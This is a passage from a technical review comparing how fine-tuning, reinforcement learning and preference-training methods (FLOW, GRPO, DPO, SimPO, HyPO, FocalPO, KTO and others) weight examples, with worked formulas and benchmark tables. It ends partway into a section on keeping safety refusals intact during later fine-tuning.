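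| Model and method | Commonsense (%) | MMLU (%) | MBPP (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, before training | 57.2 | 49.6 | 28.4 | 24.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.1 | 45.6 | 16.8 | 63.4 |
| Distance penalty | 57.0 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 62.9 |
| FLOW | 57.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 54.5 | 54.3 | 38.0 | 26.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7 | 45.3 | 17.8 | 67.0 |
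| Distance penalty | 53.6 | 51.3 | 33.6 | 66.9 |
| FLOW | 54.3 | 51.9 | 36.0 | 65.6 |

FLOW prevented most of the forgetting and lowered the GSM8K score by about one point. Some of this protection may come from smaller steps, because FLOW's learning rate was half that of ordinary fine-tuning. Sanyal and colleagues chose the rate with the best GSM8K score for each method. The distance penalty used the same rate as FLOW, and FLOW beat it by at most 2.4 points on any general test.

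FLOW gave up more performance on new tasks in image classification. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned a network trained on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, on six narrower datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning cut its average ImageNet accuracy from 79.0% to 36.9%, while FLOW kept it at 76.1%. But average accuracy on the new tasks was 86.3% with FLOW and 91.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. The gap was largest on identifying car models, where FLOW scored 74.6% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 89.9%. On dog breeds, many of which also appear in ImageNet, FLOW scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from a method that favours examples the model already handles well.

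When Sanyal and colleagues computed a separate FLOW weight for each token, Gemma scored 23.7% on GSM8K, slightly below its score before training. Most token weights were close to 0 or 1, probably because of the median rule, since most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict. If the median token has a probability of 0.95, τ is 0.05, and a token with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of about one millionth, whereas PriFT-prob would give it 0.5.

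### A delay in the direction of disagreement

Sanyal and colleagues explain FLOW's protection with a linear model that predicts a number from a list of inputs. Let e be the difference between the parameters that fit the old task and those that fit the new one. The old model's error on a new example depends only on how far the inputs extend in the direction of e. FLOW gives little weight to examples with large errors, so it removes most of the data that would move the model in that direction.

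In the simplest case, the inputs are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The proof compares ordinary training and FLOW at learning rates for which ordinary training reaches the new solution in one step. FLOW then closes only a fraction of the gap per step:

μ² = τ/(τ + 2‖e‖²)

If τ is the median squared error, μ² is about 0.19, and about 13% of the gap remains after ten steps. At each point, the model is a weighted average of the old solution and the new one.

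The gap eventually closes, because in this setting a single set of parameters fits every new label perfectly and reweighting can't change that solution. FLOW therefore protects old knowledge only if training stops before the gap closes. It also slows the model most in the direction where the old and new solutions differ, whether or not the old model was right there. The theory doesn't cover wrong labels, which would also change the final solution.

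### Subtracting a second model's loss

FLOW cannot separate a hard example that is worth learning from a bad one, because both have a high loss. A second model can help. RHO-LOSS, a 2022 method by Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, scores each example by its excess loss:

excess loss = loss under the model in training − loss under the second model

The second model trains on separate data of the same kind, and the main model then trains on the examples with the highest scores. In 2024, Rho-1 applied the idea to individual tokens in pretraining, using a second model trained on carefully selected text.

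Suppose each answer is one token and FLOW's median loss is 0.70. The probabilities in the table are those of the label.

| Label | Model in training | Second model | Excess loss | FLOW weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and already known | p = 0.90, loss 0.11 | p = 0.95, loss 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| "Canberra", model favours Sydney | p = 0.01, loss 4.61 | p = 0.90, loss 0.11 | 4.50 | 0.0014 |
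| "Melbourne", a wrong label | p = 0.01, loss 4.61 | p = 0.01, loss 4.61 | 0 | 0.0014 |
| "Canberra", both models favour Sydney | p = 0.01, loss 4.61 | p = 0.02, loss 3.91 | 0.69 | 0.0014 |

Excess loss gives the highest priority to the confident error in the second row and none to the example with the wrong label, while FLOW gives almost no weight to either. Excess loss also avoids spending training time on examples the model has already learned.

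The method needs a second model that has learned something the first has not, and usually trustworthy data to train it on. FLOW needs only the starting model. A copy of the starting model could not serve as the second model, because every excess loss would be zero at the start of training. In the last row, both models make the same mistake, so the correct label gets a low score, although it still ranks above examples that the first model already predicts well.

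### Testing what the model knows

A high loss can also mean that the model would word a correct answer differently. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) avoids this problem by having the starting model answer each training question five times, with different worked examples in the prompt. Another language model judges whether each answer matches the reference. The share of correct answers is the knowledge score, k.

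The study compares three weights for the loss on the whole answer:

familiarity = (5k + 1)/6
reverse familiarity = 1 − 5k/6
uniform = 1

Familiarity weights run from 1/6 for a question the model never answered correctly to 1 for one it always did. The reverse weights do the opposite. With either weighting, the method adds a special "I don't know" token after the reference answer if the score is zero, so the model still learns the answer but also learns to mark it as doubtful.

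A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.01 would score zero on five samples about 95% of the time. With familiarity weights, a zero score means the model trains on "Canberra" followed by the "I don't know" token, at a sixth of full strength. The score would be zero whether the model repeated one wrong city or named a different one each time, so the method treats confident errors and ignorance alike. Five samples are also few enough that a question the model answers correctly a fifth of the time would still score zero in about one case in three.

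The main experiments fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B on general questions (HaluEval), medical exam questions (MedQA) and science questions (SciQ), using familiarity weights.

| Measure (%) | HaluEval | MedQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary SFT | 31.0 | 20.4 | 62.7 |
| Accuracy, weights and "I don't know" token | 29.8 | 18.5 | 62.6 |
| Accuracy, weights only | 30.5 | 21.1 | 65.9 |
| Share of correct answers marked as doubtful | 11.4 | 21.6 | 3.7 |
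| Share of doubtful answers that were wrong | 92.1 | 91.2 | 78.3 |

If the model had marked answers at random, the last row would be about 70%, 82% and 37%, so the token is informative. But the figures imply that the model left just under half of its wrong answers unmarked on HaluEval and MedQA, and about four-fifths on SciQ.

Reverse and uniform weights led the model to doubt more of its correct answers. On MedQA, the share rose from 21.6% to 45.9% with reverse weights and 41.8% with uniform weights. The main cause may be how often the model trains on the token. On HaluEval, 48% of the training questions scored zero, but familiarity weighting cut their share of the total weight to about 19%. Keeping that share constant while changing the other weights would show whether finer differences in weight matter.

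On HaluEval and MedQA, training only on examples the model probably knew gave lower accuracy than ordinary SFT, though it gave slightly higher accuracy on SciQ. The unknown examples therefore seem to contain something useful, and giving them a weight of 1/6 keeps some of it.

### Success rates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, the model's success rate on a problem automatically affects the size of the update. The model answers each problem several times, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that problem.

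Let s be the chance that the model solves the problem. With many samples, the average reward is s, so a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − s and a wrong one has −s. The average size of the push is

s(1 − s) + (1 − s)s = 2s(1 − s)

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(s(1 − s)). This step, called group normalization, changes the average push to 2√(s(1 − s)).

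| Success rate | Push without normalization | Push with normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

If the model never solves the problem, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. GRPO's standard deviation is then also zero, and in practice the problem contributes nothing. The same is true if the model always solves the problem.

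Researchers describe the resulting "difficulty bias" in opposite ways. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that normalization gives very easy and very hard problems too much weight, and it introduced Dr. GRPO, which drops the normalization. *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that both versions give these problems too little weight. The two papers can both be correct because the first compares normalization with no normalization, while the second compares both versions with equal weighting. Normalization raises the push at s = 0.1 from 36% to 60% of the push at s = 0.5.

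*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) traces the excess weight to a change in the training objective. Without normalization, training maximises the average success rate s, so an extra percentage point counts the same on every problem. Normalization changes the objective to the average of 2 arcsin √s, which makes an extra point count more than twice as much at a success rate of 5% as at 50%. A developer who cares only about average accuracy may not want this, but it helps with hard problems. In a simulation of 6,000 independent problems, the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with normalization and 0.88 without.

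*DisCO* tests removing the weight, so that every problem with both right and wrong answers counts equally. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this variant more quickly raised the share of training problems the model always solved and lowered the share it never solved. This shows faster learning, but not necessarily better reasoning on new problems.

### When every sampled answer is wrong

Real training uses small groups of answers, often eight per problem. All the answers in a group of G get the same reward with probability

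s^G + (1 − s)^G

With G = 8 and s = 0.05, a group gives no signal 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of the problems would give no signal with eight answers each. With 64 answers each, 17% would still give none.

Small groups also distort the updates that remain. At s = 0.05, a correct answer should have a normalized advantage of about 4.4. But a group of eight with one correct answer has an apparent success rate of 0.125, which gives an advantage of 2.6. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that training underestimates the advantage of correct answers on hard problems in this way, and that normalization does not remove the bias.

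Some methods save computation by leaving out the easiest and hardest problems. DAPO discards groups in which all the rewards are equal and samples replacements. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps problems with intermediate success rates, because the training signal is strongest when the success rate is near 0.5.

None of this helps when a model is confident in a wrong answer. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.01 and answers "Sydney" nearly every time, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. Those groups don't make "Sydney" less likely, and a difficulty filter would probably remove the question. SFT on the correct answer would raise the probability of "Canberra" with a strength of 0.99 every time.

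The same property that stops reinforcement learning from correcting an error the model always makes also protects the model from a faulty answer key. If the key says "Melbourne" and the model always answers "Canberra", every reward is zero and the model doesn't change.

### Does an easy-to-hard order help?

A curriculum could indirectly help the model solve some of these unsolved problems, if practice on easier ones raises its success rate on harder ones. In *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning*, Jiang, Meng and colleagues distinguish a curriculum fixed in advance from one that depends on the model's progress. Recent evidence that fixed easy-to-hard orders help is weak.

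In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tested difficulty-based orderings on artificial arithmetic and logic problems, where difficulty depends on the structure of the reasoning. They kept the number of updates equal and tried both SFT and reinforcement learning. No order consistently beat random sampling. For example, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on problems with one to five steps and tested it on problems with 11 or more. GRPO raised its accuracy from 3% to 27% with random order and to 28% with a curriculum.

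This was not a strong test of whether curricula help a model learn to solve problems it initially can't. Before training, the same model already solved 39% of the five-step problems, the hardest in that training set, so most groups of answers would have contained both right and wrong ones. On a second type of arithmetic problem, the model initially solved only 4% of the hardest training level, and the curriculum still didn't help. But there too, random order exposed the model to easier problems throughout training.

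Ding and Ye (2026) found in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* that the best order for training examples depends on the task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B in three ways, all using SFT. One used a mixed order, which followed the curriculum but replaced half of each stage with random examples.

| Task | Random (%) | Easy to hard (%) | Mixed (%) | Adaptive (%) |
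|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 16.4 | 20.5 | 19.0 | 23.1 |
| Artificial mathematics problems | 35.3 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 42.8 |
| Programming | 60.7 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 61.9 |

Their explanation is that training on hard examples sometimes maintains the easier skills and sometimes doesn't. If gᵢ is the gradient for easy examples and gⱼ the gradient for hard ones, they measure

transfer = (gᵢ · gⱼ)/(gᵢ · gᵢ)

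A value of 0.8 means a small step on the hard examples lowers the easy examples' loss by 80% as much as a step on the easy examples would. A negative value means the step on the hard examples raises the easy examples' loss. In the last stage of the curriculum, transfer was strong for Sudoku and much weaker for the other two tasks, where the model needed to keep training on easier examples. The adaptive method in the table uses this measure to choose the mixture. It did best on all three tasks, though by only 1.2 points in programming.

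How difficulty is measured may also matter. *Level Up* (2026) reports better results from curricula whose difficulty ratings come from a series of models of different strengths. If weak models fail a problem and stronger ones solve it, the problem is probably learnable, which a single model's loss cannot show.

When the model never solves a problem, changing where it starts within the solution may work better than changing the order of the problems. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a reverse curriculum that starts the model near the end of a correct solution, where success is likely, then moves the starting point back. This suits long mathematical solutions, but a question with a one-word answer has no intermediate steps to start from.

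## Preference training against a reference model

Preference training avoids this problem by showing the model two answers, one marked as better by a person or another model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in 2023. It trains on such pairs while comparing the model with a frozen reference model, usually the starting model. The starting model's preference between the two answers therefore affects how long each pair keeps changing the model being trained.

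### The weight on a pair

An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The policy margin, m, is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, under the model being trained. The reference margin, r, is the same difference under the reference model. A negative margin means the model assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer.

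DPO rests on two assumptions. The first is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden reward and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The second is a goal from reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the average reward minus b times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best model for that goal gives each answer a probability proportional to

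reference probability × exp(reward/b)

Taking logarithms and subtracting one answer from the other removes the unknown constant, so the difference in reward equals b(m − r). DPO puts this into the Bradley–Terry formula and uses NLL:

loss = −ln σ(b(m − r))

The derivative with respect to m is −b σ(−b(m − r)). Each step therefore raises the margin with a strength of b times the weight

w = σ(−b(m − r))

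When training starts from the reference model, m equals r, so every pair has a weight of exactly one half. The prior has no effect on the weight at first, but it determines when the weight fades. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the reference model as a "data weight adjuster".

Suppose two answers differ only in their last word, which is "Canberra" in the preferred answer and "Sydney" in the rejected one. Both words follow the same context, so the softmax total cancels and the margin is the difference between their logits. DPO pushes the logit for "Canberra" up and the logit for "Sydney" down by the same amount, bw, whatever their probabilities. If the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.90, the reference margin is ln(0.01/0.90), or −4.5. With b = 0.1, a common setting, the weight has only fallen to 0.39 by the time the two words are equally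 likely. DPO can therefore correct a confident error in a single word at nearly full strength.

### A pair with a large reference margin

Whole answers can have much larger margins. The table follows a pair with a reference margin of −30, again with b = 0.1.

| Policy margin | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| −20 | 0.27 | 0.313 |
| −10 | 0.12 | 0.127 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.049 |

At a policy margin of −10, the weight has fallen to 0.12, although the model still gives the rejected answer about 22,000 times the probability of the preferred one. To rank the pair correctly, the model must reduce the loss from 0.693 to 0.049. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model ranks a pair correctly exactly when the loss is at or below −ln σ(−br). The model already ranks a pair with a reference margin of +30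 correctly at a loss of 0.693, and continues to do so until the loss exceeds 3.05. A low average loss is therefore a poor guide to how many pairs the model ranks correctly.

Even perfect training may not correct the ranking. If a share α of raters prefer the first answer, the ideal margin is

r + (1/b) ln(α/(1 − α))

With 75% of raters in favour, the second term is 11, so the ideal margin is about −19 and the rejected answer remains about 180 million times as likely as the preferred one. At b = 0.01, the same raters would move the ideal margin to +80. The value of b therefore sets how much raters must agree to reverse the reference model's ranking. A correct ranking is just as hard to reverse as a wrong one. If the reference model correctly favoured an answer by 30 and 75% of raters preferred a worse one, the ideal margin would still favour the better answer by 19.

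Most datasets record only one verdict per pair, which the formula treats as unanimous. The ideal margin is then infinite, and the reference model influences the result only through the shrinking weight and when the developer stops training.

### Rankings that training left wrong

Chen and colleagues found that several chat models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, gave the preferred answer the higher probability less than 60% of the time on most common preference datasets. One reason is that every extra token lowers an answer's total probability, and people often prefer the longer answer. On a dataset in which several people had judged each pair, Zephyr ranked 42% of pairs correctly by total probability and 54%, still close to chance, by average log-probability per token.

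Chen and colleagues calculated from the raters' verdicts that a perfectly trained Zephyr would have ranked between 90% and 100% of pairs correctly by total probability, depending on b. The optimum itself therefore seems to be wrong for only a minority of pairs, such as the −19 example, but real training stops long before reaching it.

Researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, when the validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially misranked. Training had mostly widened the margins of pairs it already ranked correctly. The model corrected many more rankings only after it had begun to overfit.

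However, ranking accuracy can improve while the model's own answers get worse. Chen and colleagues also measured Pythia's win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, in this case GPT-4, prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the parameters had moved far from those of the reference model, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the margins further damages the model's ability to write good text, which it acquired mostly in pretraining. These models are now old, but the finding is a reason to distrust ranking accuracy as evidence that a new method works.

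### Training without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model altogether. They had found that, among the training pairs on which a DPO model had improved the preferred answer's standing relative to the reference, almost half still had a higher average log-probability for the rejected answer. SimPO works directly on these averages. If d is the preferred answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's, then

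loss = −ln σ(bd − g)
weight = σ(g − bd)

where g is a target the lead must reach before the weight falls to one half. With b = 2 and g = 1, the weight is 0.73 when the averages are equal and reaches 0.5 only when the preferred answer leads by 0.5 per token.

Here the prior does affect the first update. If the answers are single words and the model favours "Sydney" over "Canberra" by 4.5, the weight starts at almost 1 and stays above 0.7 until the ranking is correct. The weight behaves the same way when a wrong label contradicts a correct belief.

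SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, after adjusting for answer length, and by up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. But removing the reference model was not enough to produce these gains. On a Mistral-7B model after SFT, the length-adjusted win rate was 15.1% with DPO and 21.5% with SimPO. When SimPO used total instead of average log-probabilities, its win rate fell to 11.9% and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. DPO's reference model partly cancels differences in length, so a method without one needs another way to correct for length.

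The win rate was 16.8% with the target g set to zero. As g rose, ranking accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but the win rate peaked and then declined, much as it had in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

Without a reference model, nothing in the loss penalizes forgetting. Meng and colleagues relied instead on a small learning rate and varied training data, and found that their models stayed fairly close to the starting point. They warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate.

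### Clipping the reference margin

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, keep the reference model only where it agrees with the label. They call the fading weight on a pair that is still misranked "premature satisfaction". Their method, HyPO, replaces a negative reference margin with zero:

weight = σ(−b(m − max(r, 0)))

For the pair with a reference margin of −30 and b = 0.1, HyPO's weight starts at 0.95, compared with 0.50 for DPO. At a policy margin of −10, HyPO's weight is 0.73 and DPO's is 0.12. HyPO's weight falls to 0.50 when the ranking becomes correct. If training changed only this margin, in small steps, DPO would need about 5.6 times as many steps as HyPO to reach zero. With 75% of raters in favour, the ideal margin is +11 under HyPO, compared with −19 under DPO. Pairs with a positive reference margin get the same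 weight under both methods.

A better reference model would not remove the problem. Yuan and colleagues calculated reference margins for three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 61,000 pairs. Even for the version already trained with SimPO, about 45% of the margins were negative.

That figure probably overstates how often the reference model prefers the worse content, because the margins use total log-probabilities. Pan and colleagues report that the shorter answer in an UltraFeedback pair is on average 46.5% shorter than the longer one, so a 300-token answer would typically be paired with one of about 160 tokens. If each extra token had a log-probability of −0.5, length alone would shift the margin by 70. Some of the pairs that HyPO clips are probably good long answers next to worse short ones, which the reference model may rank wrongly only because of their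 length.

In a controlled comparison with DPO, both methods trained the same Llama-3-8B model, which was also the reference, with b = 0.01 and the same learning rate.

| Measure (%) | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, unadjusted | 21.9 | 28.5 |

HyPO still misranked about 40% of the pairs. At b = 0.01, clipping makes little difference to a pair with a reference margin of −30, since DPO would need only about 1.2 times as many steps as HyPO to correct it. So the improvement probably came largely from pairs with margins in the hundreds, and in many of those the two answers must differ greatly in length. The unadjusted win rate also rose more than the adjusted one, which suggests that HyPO's answers were longer.

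For their main benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues also used a reference model trained with SimPO and a fixed extra margin that every pair had to exceed. This full version beat DPO by an average of 41.2% in relative terms. Averaged over four AlpacaEval scores for Llama-3 models, DPO reached 32.1%, clipping alone 36.8% and the full version 41.0%, so clipping accounted for about half of the gain.

HyPO depends on the labels being mostly reliable. Yuan and colleagues warn that when labels are very noisy and the reference model correctly ranks the rejected response higher, HyPO may amplify the labeling error. In the worked example, a wrong label on such a pair would start with almost twice the weight it has under DPO. HyPO removes the reference model's influence exactly when its ranking contradicts the label, so the method helps only if enough of those labels are right.

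### A reference model that has seen the pairs

Pan and colleagues instead change which model supplies the reference margin. Their method, Pre-DPO, first trains the starting model on the preference data with DPO or SimPO. It then freezes the result and uses it as the reference for training the original starting model with DPO on the same data.

The pairs now have different weights from the first step onward. Suppose two pairs each begin with a margin of −30, and the first run raised one to −10 and lowered the other to −35. With b = 0.1, they start the second run with weights of 0.88 and 0.38. Pre-DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model was able to learn in the first run, somewhat like the excess-loss methods for selecting examples.

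It also changes where training would end. With 75% of raters in favour, the first pair's ideal margin moves from −19 to about +1, because the reference margin is now −10. The benefit may come from this shift as much as from better weights at the start.

Across four models, Pre-DPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate by an average of 2.5 points and the Arena-Hard win rate by 2.6. Extra training doesn't explain the gain. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 36.3% after one pass of DPO, 35.2% after two passes and 39.3% with Pre-DPO, which uses as much computation as two passes of DPO.

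Pan and colleagues also split the data in half to test whether the new reference model needs to have been trained on the pairs it weights. On one half, DPO scored 11.6%, while Pre-DPO scored 13.9% with a reference model trained on the same half and 12.9% with one trained on the other half. On the second half, the corresponding scores were 13.9%, 14.1% and 13.8%, so the evidence is weak.

The first run does not separate correct labels from wrong ones that are easy to learn. If many pairs repeated the same mistake, the new reference model would probably have learned it and would give those pairs a high weight. A correct label that the first run failed to learn, perhaps because it contradicted an error the model was confident about, would get a lower weight.

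### Less weight on pairs that are moving the wrong way

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, concluded from Chen and colleagues' results that DPO wastes effort on pairs it can't correct. FocalPO reverses the idea behind focal loss by multiplying the loss by a power of p, where p = σ(b(m − r)):

loss = −p^c ln p
weight = (1 − p) p^c (1 + c ln p)

They set c to 0.05. With this value, the extra factors lower DPO's weight of 1 − p by 7% at p = 0.5, 21% at p = 0.1 and 39% at p = 0.01.

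FocalPO changes DPO's weighting only mildly. At c = 0.05, a pair at p = 0.1 still gets about seven times the weight of a pair at p = 0.9, compared with nine times under DPO, so FocalPO favours pairs with a high p only in comparison with DPO. Liu and colleagues describe the weight as highest for pairs with a relative margin close to zero, but at this value of c the formula peaks near p = 0.1, where b(m − r) is about −2.2.

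The length-adjusted AlpacaEval score still rose from 48.2% with DPO to 54.7% with FocalPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 20.6% to 22.5% on Mistral-7B. SimPO scored 53.7% and 21.5%. Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite weighting, a factor of 1 − p, and it did worse than DPO. They used an exponent of 1 for that test, 20 times the exponent in FocalPO, so the comparison between the two directions is uneven.

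### Why FocalPO and HyPO can both beat DPO

FocalPO reduces the weight of misranked pairs, while HyPO increases it. Both improve on DPO, partly because they define "misranked" differently. In HyPO, a pair is misranked when the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one, so r is negative. In FocalPO, a pair is misranked when the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's has fallen since training began, so m is below r. At the start of training, no pair is misranked in FocalPO's sense, even if the model strongly favours the rejected answer.

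The table gives the weights at b = 0.1.

| Reference margin | Policy margin | DPO | FocalPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | −30 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| −30 | −10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| +30 | +10 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| −30 | −50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

In the second row, the model has improved but still favours the rejected answer. HyPO raises the weight sharply, and FocalPO does not change it. In the third row, the model favours the preferred answer, but by less than before. Only FocalPO changes the weight here, by lowering it.

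The two methods conflict in the last row, where the preferred answer started behind and has fallen further. Such pairs may be uncommon, because Chen and colleagues found that the margins of initially misranked pairs generally rose during DPO training. A large fall could indicate that the label contradicts most of the other data, which would justify FocalPO's lower weight. Nobody seems to have checked the labels of these pairs.

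FocalPO also does little about the problem that motivated it. The pairs that Chen and colleagues found uncorrected were misranked in HyPO's sense, and most had moved in the right direction. FocalPO gives those pairs almost the same small weight as DPO does.

Yuan and colleagues compared both methods with DPO and SimPO on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval test. The base models had first gone through SFT on the same chat data.

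| Method | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| FocalPO | 25.8 | 35.9 | 27.2 | 45.1 |
| SimPO | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| HyPO, full version | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

These results confirm that FocalPO improves on DPO, though by less than a point on one model. HyPO's lead over the others depends on what it adds to clipping. With clipping alone, it scored 28.8% on the Llama-3 base model, slightly above FocalPO and below SimPO.

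### A weight that fades in both directions

KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses, doesn't need pairs. It trains on single answers marked desirable or undesirable, and compares each answer's log-probability with its value under the reference model. Let u be the change in that log-probability minus an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. For a desirable answer,

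loss = 1 − σ(bu)
weight = σ(bu)(1 − σ(bu))

KTO reverses the sign of u for an undesirable answer. The weight is 0.25 when u is zero and falls to 0.018 when bu is 4 or −4. If the loss were −ln σ(bu), as in DPO, the weight at bu = −4 would be 0.98. KTO's gradient is the gradient of that loss multiplied by σ(bu), just as DFT's gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by p.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this helps with noisy feedback, since a very negative u for an answer labeled desirable may mean the label is wrong. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn, and suggest a lower b and more passes through the data to compensate. Every u is zero at the start of training, so the filter can't yet separate bad labels from good ones. It works only after training on other examples has made the mislabeled answer less likely than under the reference model.

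KTO also differs from DPO when raters disagree. Suppose 75% of raters mark an answer desirable and 25% undesirable. The two labels push with equal weight in opposite directions, so the net push is half that weight in the majority's favour, however far the model has moved. DPO's push would reach zero at the ideal margin, which may still favour the minority's answer, as the margin of −19 does in the earlier example. KTO's push becomes very small but has no such stopping point.

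Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, treating preferred answers as desirable and rejected ones as undesirable. The table shows accuracy on school math (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BBH).

| Method | GSM8K (%) | BBH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with the logarithmic loss | 42.5 | 43.2 |
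| KTO without a reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 |

The fourth row is the most direct evidence about the weight. Restoring a strong push on answers with a very negative u removed 11 points of KTO's 13.5-point advantage over DPO in mathematics and its entire advantage on BBH. Removing the reference model lowered scores less.

KTO does less well at producing answers that judges prefer. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it matched or beat DPO in win rate for models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. But Yuan and colleagues found that it scored slightly below DPO on three of their four models and far below it on the Mistral base model (12.9% compared with 22.6%).

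### Win rates and retained skills

Win rates on chat prompts don't show whether preference training preserved what the model could already do. Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy on GSM8K. Before preference training, it was 75.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 38.8% for Mistral-7B. Each cell gives the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate, then GSM8K accuracy.

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B |
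|---|---|---|
| KTO | 33.1 / 77.5 | 14.9 / 46.6 |
| DPO | 48.2 / 75.4 | 20.6 / 31.8 |
| SimPO | 53.7 / 70.7 | 21.5 / 31.5 |
| FocalPO | 54.7 / 72.6 | 22.5 / 33.0 |

KTO had the lowest win rates and was the only one of the four methods that improved mathematics scores. On Llama-3, the two methods with the highest win rates lowered mathematics scores the most. Other teams had trained several of the models and released them publicly, so differences in training may account for part of the pattern. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.3 points, which suggests that the models lost little factual knowledge.

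HyPO has a similar drawback. Yuan and colleagues report that it maintained or improved performance on every other task they tested, but their GSM8K scores don't support this. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 74.8% to 73.5% with DPO, 71.3% with SimPO and 70.3% with HyPO. HyPO also scored below DPO on GSM8K for two of the other three models, including by five points for the Llama-3 base model. But its average over six tasks was higher than DPO's for three of the four models, mainly because of gains on science questions and on a test of common misconceptions.

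The reference model may therefore help preserve mathematical skill even when the training pairs are unrelated to mathematics, because it limits how far each pair can move the shared parameters. Comparing HyPO and DPO at equal distance from the starting model would show whether the loss of skill comes from clipping those particular pairs or simply from moving further.

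## Limiting change to safety behaviour and in unlearning

DPO compares the probabilities that the current model and a reference model assign to pairs of answers. The ratio of these probabilities can also control training on a single answer or token. Developers have used it to stop later fine-tuning from weakening a model's refusals, and to remove unwanted knowledge without badly damaging the rest of the model.

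### A limit on each token

A company that has trained a model to refuse harmful requests may let customers fine-tune it on their own data, which can weaken the refusals even when the data are harmless. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, designed a loss that resists this. Its reference is the aligned model, meaning the model as it stood after safety training. Let r be the target token's current probability p divided by its probability under the aligned model. Then

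loss = −(2/b) ln σ(b ln r) = (2/b) ln(1 + r^(−b))

The derivative with respect to ln p is −2/(1 + r^b), while for NLL it is −1. The token's weight is therefore

w = 2/(1 + r^b)

| Rise above the aligned model | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tenfold | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Hundredfold | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

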